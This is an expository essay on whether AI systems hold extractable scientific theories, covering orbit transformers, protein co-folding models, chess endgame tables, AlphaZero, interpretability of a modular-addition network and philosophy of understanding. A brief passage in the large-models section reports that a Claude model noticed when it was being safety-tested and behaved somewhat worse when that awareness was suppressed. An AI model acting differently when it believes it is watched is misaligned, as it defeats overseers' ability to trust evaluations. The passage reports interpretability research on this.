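The reason for choosing two is that Newton's laws determine a planet's acceleration from its position. Over a short time step Δ*t*, this gives approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

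Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line at the same speed. For example, suppose the orbit is a circle of radius 1, the acceleration at that distance is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was last at (0.980, −0.199), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts it by 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is back on the circle. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse by its shape alone, so the network has to work out the bend in the path from something like the force.

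Liu and colleagues measured how well they could read the force, and the size and shape of the ellipse, from the activity inside each network:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

So the original network did lack Newton's law, but transformers do not inevitably fail this way. Vafa had not claimed that they do. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, he said the question was whether AI models had progressed from prediction to world models so far, not whether they could.

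The second result also has limits. All the planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe. They read the force from the network's activity, which is an easier test because the equation above makes the force roughly a weighted sum of three positions. Any network that accurately predicts the third position from the other two comes close to calculating the force anyway.

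Liu and colleagues also knew in advance that Newton's laws need only two positions. Someone who didn't know the law could not have chosen the design this way, and judging the networks by accuracy would have wrongly favored the ellipse-fitting one. It predicted better over long periods because noise in single positions matters less when there are 100 of them.

The ellipse-fitting network contains a model of its task, because the ellipse and the planet's place on it are enough to predict an undisturbed orbit. The experiment is therefore consistent with the premise that a good performer must contain a model, but that model may be Kepler's, which could not predict how the orbit would change if the sun lost half its mass.

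Researchers can get closer to Newton's law of gravitation by building more of his mechanics into the network. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of data on the sun, the planets and the larger moons. They built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Each body's acceleration was the total force on it divided by a number the network had to learn, and any two bodies exerted equal and opposite forces on each other. Symbolic regression on the learned force gave the law of gravitation, which they had not built in. When they refitted the learned numbers using this formula, the results matched the real masses almost perfectly.

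### Proteins with altered binding sites

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, usually one with low energy. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. Newer "co-folding" models, including AlphaFold 3, also predict where a small molecule such as a drug will bind. When the binding site is known, AlphaFold 3 places more than 93% of such molecules correctly, compared with about 60% for a standard physics-based program.

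Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four co-folding models by damaging the binding site. One example was the human protein CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. In three separate versions of the protein, they replaced all 11 amino acids that touch the ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, with the bulky phenylalanine, or each with an amino acid as unlike it as possible. They also ran physical simulations to check whether ATP would still bind.

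| Binding site | Time ATP spends bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All four put ATP in the site |
| Glycine | 42% | All four kept it in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | Two kept it entirely in the site, and two moved it partly |
| Unlike substitutes | 0% | All four kept it in the site |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, since ATP often stays bound in the simulation too. The other two results are much stronger evidence. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, but three of the four models behaved similarly with a second protein that was not. The fourth had failed to place the molecule correctly even in the unaltered site. Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites in a standard set of 285 complexes and gave them to AlphaFold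 3. Whichever change they made, more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position.

The models' inputs may explain much of this. Besides the protein's own sequence, most of these models use the sequences of related proteins and the known structures of similar ones. Searching with 11 amino acids altered probably finds the same relatives as before, so most of the model's input still describes the undamaged protein. Other researchers have found the same insensitivity in tests without a small molecule. According to *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold*, which covers 200 proteins, AlphaFold 3's predicted structures hardly change until about 40% of the amino acids are altered.

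There is also good evidence that these models have learned some physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, suggested that an earlier version of AlphaFold had learned something like an energy function, a score that is best when a protein has its natural shape. On their account, it needs the related sequences mainly to search the enormous number of possible shapes. They tested this on 133 proteins, with thousands of candidate shapes each. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and a candidate shape, but no related sequences, and calculated a score from its confidence and how closely its output matched the candidate.

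The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' true quality, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta's hand-designed energy function. AlphaFold's own predictions were poor without related sequences or a candidate shape, so it could rank good structures highly even when it couldn't produce them. These results are consistent with those for damaged binding sites, because the candidates were all shapes for natural proteins, and a score can rank those well without responding correctly to an unnatural change.

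### A missing model or a hidden one

A model that fails a test may lack the relevant knowledge, or may have it but not use it under the test conditions. Researchers can tell which by changing those conditions without giving the model new information about the answer. If its predictions then follow the physics, it must already have contained the knowledge. Roney and Ovchinnikov did this by removing the related sequences and supplying candidate structures of varying quality.

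*Boltz-Perturb* reports a similar result for Boltz-2, a recent co-folding model. Adding noise to some of its internal signals, with no retraining, raised the share of 62 test cases in which it found the right binding position from 17.7% to 30.6%, though nearly 70% still failed. Random noise contains no information about where a molecule binds, so in the additional successful cases that information was already in the model, but its usual procedure missed it.

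Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of activity that represents electric charge in three protein models, including Boltz-1, one of the four that Masters and colleagues tested. They altered it so that two neighbouring spiral segments of a protein appeared to carry opposite charges. Opposite charges attract, and in many cases the segments unwound and lined up side by side to form a hairpin. In one of the models, they also gave the two strands of existing hairpins the same charge, and the strands moved about 10 ångströms apart. These models evidently represent some electrostatics and use it in folding. This agrees with another of Masters and colleagues' tests, in which they replaced the negative charges on an ATP-like molecule with three positive ones and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly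 out of the site.

It is harder to show that a model lacks something than that it has it, because another test might still find it. Failures are more convincing when researchers can also show that the model lacks something it would need to succeed. The orbit network's poor map of positions does more to explain its strange forces than further failures at predicting force would, though Liu and colleagues accept that the network might have stored a better map in a form their straight-line fit could not detect. *Boltz-1 as a force field* similarly traces Boltz-1's failures to the way it encodes distances between atoms, which makes energies hard to learn. Simple changes to the design improved its learning considerably.

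Finding a quantity inside a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues showed that their models use charge by altering it and observing that the predicted structure changed. Liu and colleagues only read the force from their two-position network. A stronger test would increase the force inside the network and check whether the planet's predicted path bends more sharply towards the sun.

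## Getting a theory out of a black box

Liu and colleagues could find a force inside their network because they already knew Newton's law, and so knew what to look for. People who hope to learn something new from a skilled performer don't have that help. The argument's second premise, that people can extract the performer's model, is therefore hardest to satisfy in the cases where it would be most useful. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because its procedure returns only a table of probabilities for states that someone has already named. Researchers have tried to extract more than that from tables of perfect play in chess endings, a chess program, a model of judges' decisions and a small network that does sums.

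### Perfect play in a table

A chess endgame table lists every position with a given handful of pieces, along with the result of perfect play and usually the number of moves needed. A player who looks up each move plays optimally. Anyone can read every entry, but there may still be a theory to extract from them.

A computer builds the table backwards from checkmate. For an ending that White is trying to win, the method is as follows:

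1. List every possible position of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark the positions in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Among the positions with White to move, mark any from which at least one move leads to a marked position.
4. Among the positions with Black to move, mark any in which Black can move but every legal move leads to a marked position.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new positions turn up. White can't force a win from the rest.

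The round in which the computer marks a position gives the length of the win. After a capture, the computer looks up the result in a table it has already built for fewer pieces. The program needs the rules of chess but no advice about how to play.

In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson built the table for king and two bishops against king and knight. Chess books had long treated this ending as a draw in general, largely because Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had described in 1851 a defensive position near the corner that seemed to hold. Thompson's table proved that the two bishops generally win, though it can take them 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate. (A player may claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the longest of these wins don't count in a tournament.)

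The fact that two bishops beat a knight is a small piece of theory that people got by counting table entries, but it doesn't help anyone win the ending. John Roycroft, a leading scholar of chess endings, studied this one to try to learn how to win it. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that later tests showed he had achieved at least partial mastery but could not master the whole ending. A student can learn from a table that one bishop move wins in 40 and another in 52, but not what the better move achieves or which other positions call for the same idea.

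Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, then turned with Jean Hayes-Michie to the ending of two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions and which they thought even less accessible to human beings. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest solutions and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all asked that their comments stay private. Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed this to awe at the complexity of the problem, though busy grandmasters may have had other reasons.

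The table itself also caused problems. The only way Michie and Hayes-Michie knew to check such a table was to build another from scratch and compare the two. When they moved their systems to a new computer, discrepancies appeared that took five months to resolve.

Later work was more encouraging. John Nunn, a grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, studied tables for endings such as rook and pawn against rook and wrote books of readable advice from them. So a sufficiently expert and patient person can get usable ideas out of a table, but only by proposing the ideas and using the table to check them.

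### Michie's three grades

Michie wanted machines to do more of this work. He thought it dangerous to automate things like air-traffic control and nuclear accident warnings unless people could follow the rules that the computers used. In 1988 he proposed three grades of machine learning:

- A *weak* learner predicts better as it gets more data.
- A *strong* learner also puts what it has learned into an explicit symbolic form.
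- An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches this to people, who then do better than they would have done by studying the data alone.

Most modern machine learning reaches only the weak grade, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), including AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the highest grade is useful because it makes explanation an empirical matter. Researchers can compare the test scores of people who have the explanation with those of people who don't. Roycroft's partial mastery is what a person can manage with the data alone, so a machine that taught this ending would have to get its students past that level.

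In the first experiment to meet the highest standard, 22 students studied examples from an invented chemistry and tried to find the rule for which reactions gave off heat. The rule had the same form as "X is a grandparent of Y", but without the familiar words. Only one student found it. The other 21 averaged 1.8 on a test with new cases. After they read a rule that a program had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.2 on a similar test. Practice explains little of this, because another 21 students who saw the rule from the start averaged 4.3. Evidently, people can easily use some rules that they have trouble discovering themselves.

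Explanations can also do harm. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple two-player games using rules that a machine had learned. People learned significantly better with rules within their mental capacity, but with rules that were too demanding, they did significantly worse than people who had learned without help.

In a later trial, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught 144 people to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. The best test splits the gates that might be faulty as evenly as possible. If there are eight, a test that divides them four and four always leaves four to check, while a test of a single gate usually leaves seven. A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models turned the rules into explanations in plain English.

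People who read these explanations did not do significantly better than people who had only practised, either on circuits or on two related problems (a blocked water pipe and a search through an ordered list). Yet the language models that Ai and colleagues used as judges had rated such explanations above the hand-made ones that had worked in earlier studies. Short explanations by human experts seemed to help people who had started well, but Ai and colleagues found this by dividing their sample after the main comparison had failed, so it needs another trial. Newer models might write better explanations, but the judges' error is harder to dismiss, because they gave higher ratings to detailed, structured explanations, and the extra length may have stopped people from learning.

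### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from the network's activity, though they had to choose the concepts first.

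Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, wanted concepts that people did not have. They assumed that AlphaZero's network represents a concept as a weighted sum of the numbers that make up its activity, and searched for the weights like this:

1. Take a position from which AlphaZero's search clearly prefers one line of play to another.
2. Record the network's activity at each step of both lines.
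3. Find weights that make the sum higher in the preferred line at every step, with as many of the weights as possible at zero.
4. Look for other positions in which the same weights pick out the preferred line, and use these as examples of the concept.

Suppose the activity at one step is just three numbers, 5, 2 and 7 in the preferred line and 3, 4 and 7 in the other. A weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the others gives sums of 5 and 3, so these weights pass. (In some cases AlphaZero prefers a line because it *avoids* something, and the preferred line should then have the lower sum.)

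Weights can pass by accident, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed examples of it to another AI player that did not know it, and kept the concept only if that player then got better at similar positions. To test whether it was novel, they compared the activity of AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games. In the network's last layers, AlphaZero's games produced a greater variety of patterns, and they kept concepts that depended on the extra patterns. A concept that passes the novelty filter is missing from a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, but some human player may still know it.

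They then taught the surviving concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters. Each player tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If these counts are right, the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before.

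The study also had no control group. Grandmasters who spent the same time on other hard puzzles might have improved as much, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. A player who starts at 0% can only stay the same or improve. The players may also have learned what sort of move AlphaZero tends to play, which would raise their scores without making them stronger. The main text of the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says only that the results "suggest an improvement", although the abstract still presents them as showing that such teaching is possible.

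Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters probably did not receive a theory. In one example, Black's king is exposed, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and add that such labels are hard to give without oversimplifying. Nobody could find the queen move from that description. The grandmasters studied examples, much as an apprentice might learn by following our prospector around. If they did learn, they acquired AlphaZero's skill without anyone having written it down.

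### Photographs of defendants

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) aimed for something that people could write down. Using data from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, they trained a neural network to predict, from a defendant's mug shot alone, whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial.

The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions, which may be a small share of the total variation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with all the available information accounts for 12% of the variation in judges' decisions. The photograph would then account for up to 6%, and 88% would be unpredictable.

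Looking at the photographs is a poor way to find out what the network responds to, because any two faces differ in many ways. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore used another network to generate artificial faces. They gradually altered each face in the direction that most changed the predicted chance of jail, which produced pairs of faces that differed mainly in the features affecting the prediction. They then asked ordinary people to describe the difference within each pair.

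People said that the face with the lower chance of jail looked better groomed. Ludwig and Mullainathan had other people rate real mug shots for grooming and found that judges did jail well-groomed defendants less often. When they repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, people described the face as heavy, meaning wide or full, and defendants with heavy faces were also less likely to go to jail. Neither race and other demographic differences nor the facial features psychologists had already studied explained these results. Experts did not seem to know about either feature.

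These are explicit claims that a researcher could test in another county without the network. But they describe only part of what the network detects, and they may not identify the cause. A defendant may look unkempt because the police arrested him drunk at three in the morning, and the judge may be responding to that. Ludwig and Mullainathan present their method as a way to produce hypotheses. Showing that grooming itself affects judges would still require an experiment that varied grooming alone.

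The method required relatively little expertise, since the people who named the features needed no knowledge of law or neural networks. But it works only when people can see the difference and have a word for it. Someone who used it on AlphaZero's chess positions would probably have got only surface descriptions, such as "the queen has moved".

### Adding with trigonometry

Researchers have worked out how some very small networks calculate their answers. The best-known of these networks does *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 9 = 5, because the hand passes 12 and starts again.

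In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that added numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to do the rest. They found that it used trigonometry, though nobody had told it how to do the sums.

The 12-hour clock is enough to show how it works. Each hour is 30°, so the network turns 8 into an angle of 240° and 9 into one of 270°, and represents each angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines them using rules from school trigonometry:

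cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = (−0.5)(0) − (−0.87)(−1) = −0.87

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = (−0.87)(0) + (−0.5)(−1) = 0.5

The angle with this cosine and sine is 150°, which is 5 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum. The right answer scores 1 because its angle from the sum is zero.

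The neighbouring hours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. On a clock with 113 hours, they would score 0.998, and small errors could easily produce the wrong answer. The network solves this by doing the calculation at several speeds at once and adding the scores. On the 12-hour clock, for example, a second hand could move 150° for each hour instead of 30°:

| Candidate | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
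|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| **5** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 6 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 11 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer now leads by 1.00 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five speeds.

The researchers tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing one of the five speeds made its answers much worse. Removing the parts of its scores that did not belong to any of the five speeds made its answers slightly better. This is stronger evidence than reading a quantity from the network's activity, because the account predicted the effect of each change.

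The account also explained why the network first did perfectly on the sums it had seen and badly on the others, then much later suddenly became good at the others too. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it was in place at each stage of training. The network had been building it gradually, well before its answers to new sums improved.

This is about as good as extraction has been, and the conditions were very favourable. The network was tiny and had a single task, and the researchers already knew all the right answers and the trigonometry. Even then, the theory did not cover every network that does the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes in design led some networks to average the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles. Perfect answers to all 12,769 sums would not reveal which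 method a network was using.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

People can easily mistake a plausible story about a network for an understanding of it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring understanding of a network by how short a proof of the network's accuracy that understanding makes possible.

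Anyone can prove that the clock network is accurate by running it on every sum. This takes 12,769 sums with 113 candidate answers each, or about 1.4 million scores, and requires no understanding. Someone who knows the trigonometry can give a much shorter proof by using what the sums have in common. If the network followed the method exactly, a candidate's score would depend only on how many hours it was from the right answer. There are only 113 such distances, so 113 scores would prove that the network gets every sum right.

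Proof length can't be the only measure, because a proof that a network is right at least 0% of the time can be very short. Gross and colleagues therefore also looked at how much accuracy each proof guaranteed. They wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and applied them to 151 separately trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the networks worked. The guarantees were better when that understanding was more faithful to the network.

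The measure can expose gaps in an explanation that looks complete. Nanda and colleagues had shown that one layer of the clock network in effect multiplies cosines and sines, but they had not fully explained how it does so without built-in multiplication. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues needed an answer to shorten the proof for "pizza" networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), they found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each unit.

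Real networks only approximate such methods, and the errors are a serious problem for short proofs. Suppose a score contains 100 errors of 0.01 each, some positive and some negative. They mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But unless we check the errors one by one in the proof, we have to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and the total is 1. On our 12-hour clock, an error that large would cancel the right answer's whole lead. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such patternless errors as a key obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

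A short proof may be unreadable, so the measure captures how much structure someone has found in a network but gives little indication of whether other people can follow it. The measure also requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for sums but not for a request for advice.

### Large models

Nobody has worked out the methods of a large language model in comparable detail, and for some leading researchers this is no longer the main aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these tools as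 a basis for monitoring its models, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the clock network, has made a similar change with his team at Google DeepMind. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he gives the example of Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often remarked during safety tests that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with this suspicion, and when they suppressed them, the model behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests. They learned something important about the test results without knowing how the rest of the model worked. In Michie's terms, they had an explicit statement about one aspect of the model, which is much less than a theory of how it does its tasks.

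Researchers might get further by having AI systems investigate black boxes. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave language models three kinds of black box to work out: short programs that turn a list of numbers into a single number, rules for which strings of letters are allowed, and equations for how much a consumer values a basket of goods. One of the string rules allows any number of As followed by the same number of Bs.

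When the main model, GPT-4o, received only examples, it stopped improving after about ten, while a statistical method designed for each problem kept improving up to 100. Geng and colleagues examined 20 bad failures with programs and 20 with equations. In 17 of the program failures, the model had invented something too complicated, and in 16 of the equation failures, it had neglected some of the data.

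The model did much better when it could choose its own questions. After seeing AB and AABB, for example, it could ask whether AAB was allowed. When Geng and colleagues gave the same questions and answers to a second copy of the model, it did worse than the first. They conclude that the model benefits from testing its own hypotheses, as people do. But the second copy didn't receive the first one's written analysis, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra reasoning.

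GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger, so its scores are a poor guide to what AI investigators can do now. But their work will remain hard to grade. Geng and colleagues could grade every answer because they knew what was in each box. For the programs and the strings of letters, a language model compared the answer with a correct description, and for the equations they calculated how far the model's numbers were from the true ones. When an investigator studies AlphaZero or a large language model, graders have no correct answer to compare its explanation with. Judging the explanation by how good it sounds is unreliable, because the circuit trial showed that language models can prefer explanations that teach people nothing. A better check would be to use the explanation to predict what the black box will do in new cases, or after someone has altered its internal activity,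 and then test the prediction.

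## Whether correct answers amount to understanding

Even if researchers could extract everything a black box contains, they might not understand it. The argument's last premise is that what they extract is a theory people can understand. The simplest way to test this premise is to imagine a black box that is never wrong.

### An oracle that is always right

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that always correctly predicts the outcome of a particle physics experiment, the products of a chemical reaction or the function of a protein. Such an oracle would transform science and technology, but they think scientists would still want to grasp how the predictions came about. The philosopher Carl Hempel, however, who did much to clarify what a scientific explanation is, thought understanding was a subjective by-product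 of research that philosophers of science could ignore.

Hempel had a point, since people can easily feel that they understand something when they don't. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks avoid this problem by defining understanding as an ability. On their account, people can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

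In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), De Regt and Dieks use the example of the theory that a gas consists of tiny moving particles. Anyone who knows this theory can see, without doing any arithmetic, that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure, because the particles will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. They can see in the same way that squeezing the gas into half the space will raise the pressure, because the particles will have less far to travel between hits.

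The oracle could give the pressure to ten decimal places at any temperature. But a scientist who wanted to know whether heating raises the pressure would have to ask about two temperatures and compare the answers. After enough questions she might notice a pattern and guess that it holds for other gases too. She would then have made a small theory herself, using the oracle only for data. If the oracle could also predict human behaviour, a user might ask it for the text of a physics textbook from the year 2200, but the theory in it would be the work of future physicists.

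So the oracle fails de Regt and Dieks's criterion, however accurate it is. Whether a theory meets the criterion depends on who is using it. A theory that is intelligible to a chemist may mean nothing to an economist, though training or a good diagram can change this. An account that nobody can follow today may therefore become intelligible later.

The criterion also doesn't require the theory to be true. A physician who believed in the four humours could infer at once that a feverish patient had too much blood and should be bled. De Regt accepts that false theories can give genuine understanding. People who find this hard to accept can add a requirement of accuracy, which the oracle would meet but the theory of humours would not.

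Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries about an intermediate case, in which AI systems produce theories that predict very accurately but use concepts no human can follow. These would not be theories in the sense used here, because people could not use them to derive answers to new questions. Jeannot points out that we might then need AI to explain them to us as well.

### Microscope, muse and agent

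Krenn and colleagues distinguish three ways a machine might contribute to understanding. It can be a *computational microscope*, which provides information that experiments can't yet reach. It can be a *muse*, which surprises people into new ideas. Or it can be an *agent of understanding*, which itself generalises concepts and applies them to new phenomena.

Simulations of the virus that causes Covid are an example of the microscope. They revealed previously unknown biological functions of the sugars attached to the spike protein, and these functions differ depending on whether the spike is open or closed.

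Krenn and colleagues' example of the muse is a computer search for the structure of ammonia at high pressure. The researchers expected densely packed NH₃ molecules, but the search returned alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄, as if half the molecules had each transferred a hydrogen nucleus to a neighbour. The researchers recognised this as an acid-base reaction. Chemists can now use the idea of spontaneous ionisation under pressure without running a simulation.

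The ammonia search passes de Regt and Dieks's test, but only because chemists already had the concepts of acid and base. If the structure had matched nothing they knew, it would have been just as correct but much less useful. Similarly, Krenn and colleagues imagine a machine that discovers the best battery material ever, and they would not count this as understanding unless chemists could apply the underlying principle elsewhere. By the same standard, they called AlphaFold an oracle in 2022, though they allowed that it might help people reach an understanding later.

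They had found no example of an agent of understanding. Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, is probably the best early candidate. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recounts, Adam stored its background knowledge and rival hypotheses as statements in logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. People could read Adam's conclusions, but they had also designed the language it reasoned in. According to the same survey, how a machine can invent concepts that its designers didn't supply is still an unsolved problem.

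### Evidence that links a model to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan doubts that the hidden workings of a model are the main obstacle to understanding. Her argument in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) runs roughly as follows:

1. People can use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing everything about how the model works.
2. What they do need is evidence that connects the model to the phenomenon.
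3. For many machine-learning models, this evidence is weak.
4. So when such a model fails to give us understanding, the weak evidence is to blame, and not the fact that the model is a black box.

She calls the weakness of this evidence *link uncertainty*.

Sullivan supports the opening premise with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Counters of two colours sit on a board, and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours share its colour. Even when the required share is small, the board ends up divided into blocks of a single colour. People can learn from the model without knowing how it was programmed. Whether it explains segregation in Chicago depends on evidence about why people there move house.

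Sullivan then compares two networks. One classifies skin lesions from photographs. Its link uncertainty is fairly low, because doctors already know that a lesion's appearance is closely related to whether it is cancerous. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site, and the researchers who trained it suggested that hormones before birth affect the shape of the face. Its link uncertainty is high, because the network may be responding to make-up, glasses or the angle of the camera. Opacity can't explain this difference, because the two networks are about equally opaque.

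Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that if understanding means being able to explain why something happens, our ignorance of how these networks work does limit what we can understand with them.

I think the Schelling example supports the reply. We may not know how the programmer moved the counters in the computer's memory, but we know the rule that makes them move, and that rule is the whole explanation. In the skin network, nobody knows the rule. Even with perfect evidence for the link, a doctor would learn only that something in the photograph indicates cancer, which she already knew. Sullivan is probably right that people can't get understanding from a model without evidence for the link, but that evidence isn't enough by itself.

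It may be enough for trust, though. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, regard their work as continuous with Sullivan's and test it on a difficult case, the Event Horizon Telescope. The telescope combines radio telescopes around the world into an array with roughly the resolution of a single dish the size of the Earth. The array samples its target so sparsely that many very different images fit the same data, so astronomers have to add assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be, to arrive at one. They are also falling behind. The telescope observes for about a week a year, yet an image made from 2018 data came out only in 2024, and a planned extension would observe for about three months a year. Machine learning could make the imaging considerably faster.

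Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on a network they cannot interpret, as long as other methods independently check its results. In that case, they see little need to make the network explainable. After all, people can establish that an instrument is reliable without understanding how it works.

Their concern is opacity in the physics. Astronomers simulate the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, but don't fully understand why these simulations succeed or fail. A network that depends on the simulations inherits their faults. Independent checks can establish that a picture of the plasma is right. Opacity does more damage when astronomers try to explain why the plasma looks that way, because the explanation has to come from the simulations.

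### Language models as theories of language

Chomsky held that every speaker has mastered a grammar. To explain how children do this, he argued that the speech they hear doesn't provide enough evidence to settle the rules, so they must be born with constraints on what a human language can be. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and they call the inborn constraints universal grammar.

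In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that chatbots had overturned this. His case goes roughly like this:

1. If children need universal grammar, then a learner without it should not be able to master a language.
2. Language models have mastered languages, although their design is "relatively unconstrained".
3. They have needed enormous amounts of text, but methods for training them on small amounts will inevitably improve.
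4. So a child could learn a language without universal grammar.

He also made the bolder claim that language models are themselves theories of language. They are precise enough to run on a computer, they cover far more of a language than any written grammar does, and researchers can compare them by how well they predict what people say.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) disputed most of this in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, yet they produce largely grammatical sentences by the age of three. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, on 300 billion words and word fragments, roughly 10,000 times what a three-year-old has heard. Kodner and colleagues doubted that anyone would close this gap, because the field had always progressed by using more data. Results from the BabyLM Challenge, which started the same year, count against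 this doubt. Researchers trained models on no more than 100 million words, and the best entries rivalled some models trained on far more.

Kodner and colleagues object more convincingly to the idea that the models are unconstrained. A learner who knows only that "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" might conclude that questions move the first "is" or the "is" of the main clause. The two rules produce different questions only for longer sentences, such as "The dog that is barking is hungry". Kodner and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks learned from a few examples that fitted both a rule about linear order and a rule about hierarchical structure. Transformers apparently learned the hierarchical rule, while some other designs learned the linear one. So the transformer's design favors the hierarchical rule, even though nobody built in that preference as a theory of grammar.

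Kodner and colleagues also cite a mathematical result that no method can learn every pattern a computer could generate, from any kind of data, in a reasonable time. A learner that succeeds with little data must therefore favour some patterns over others, and they suggest that this bias is some form of universal grammar. But it could be a preference for hierarchy that helps equally with music or computer programs. The result implies that the learner must have constraints, but not that these must be specific to language. Language-specific constraints were the part of Chomsky's view that Piantadosi most wanted to refute.

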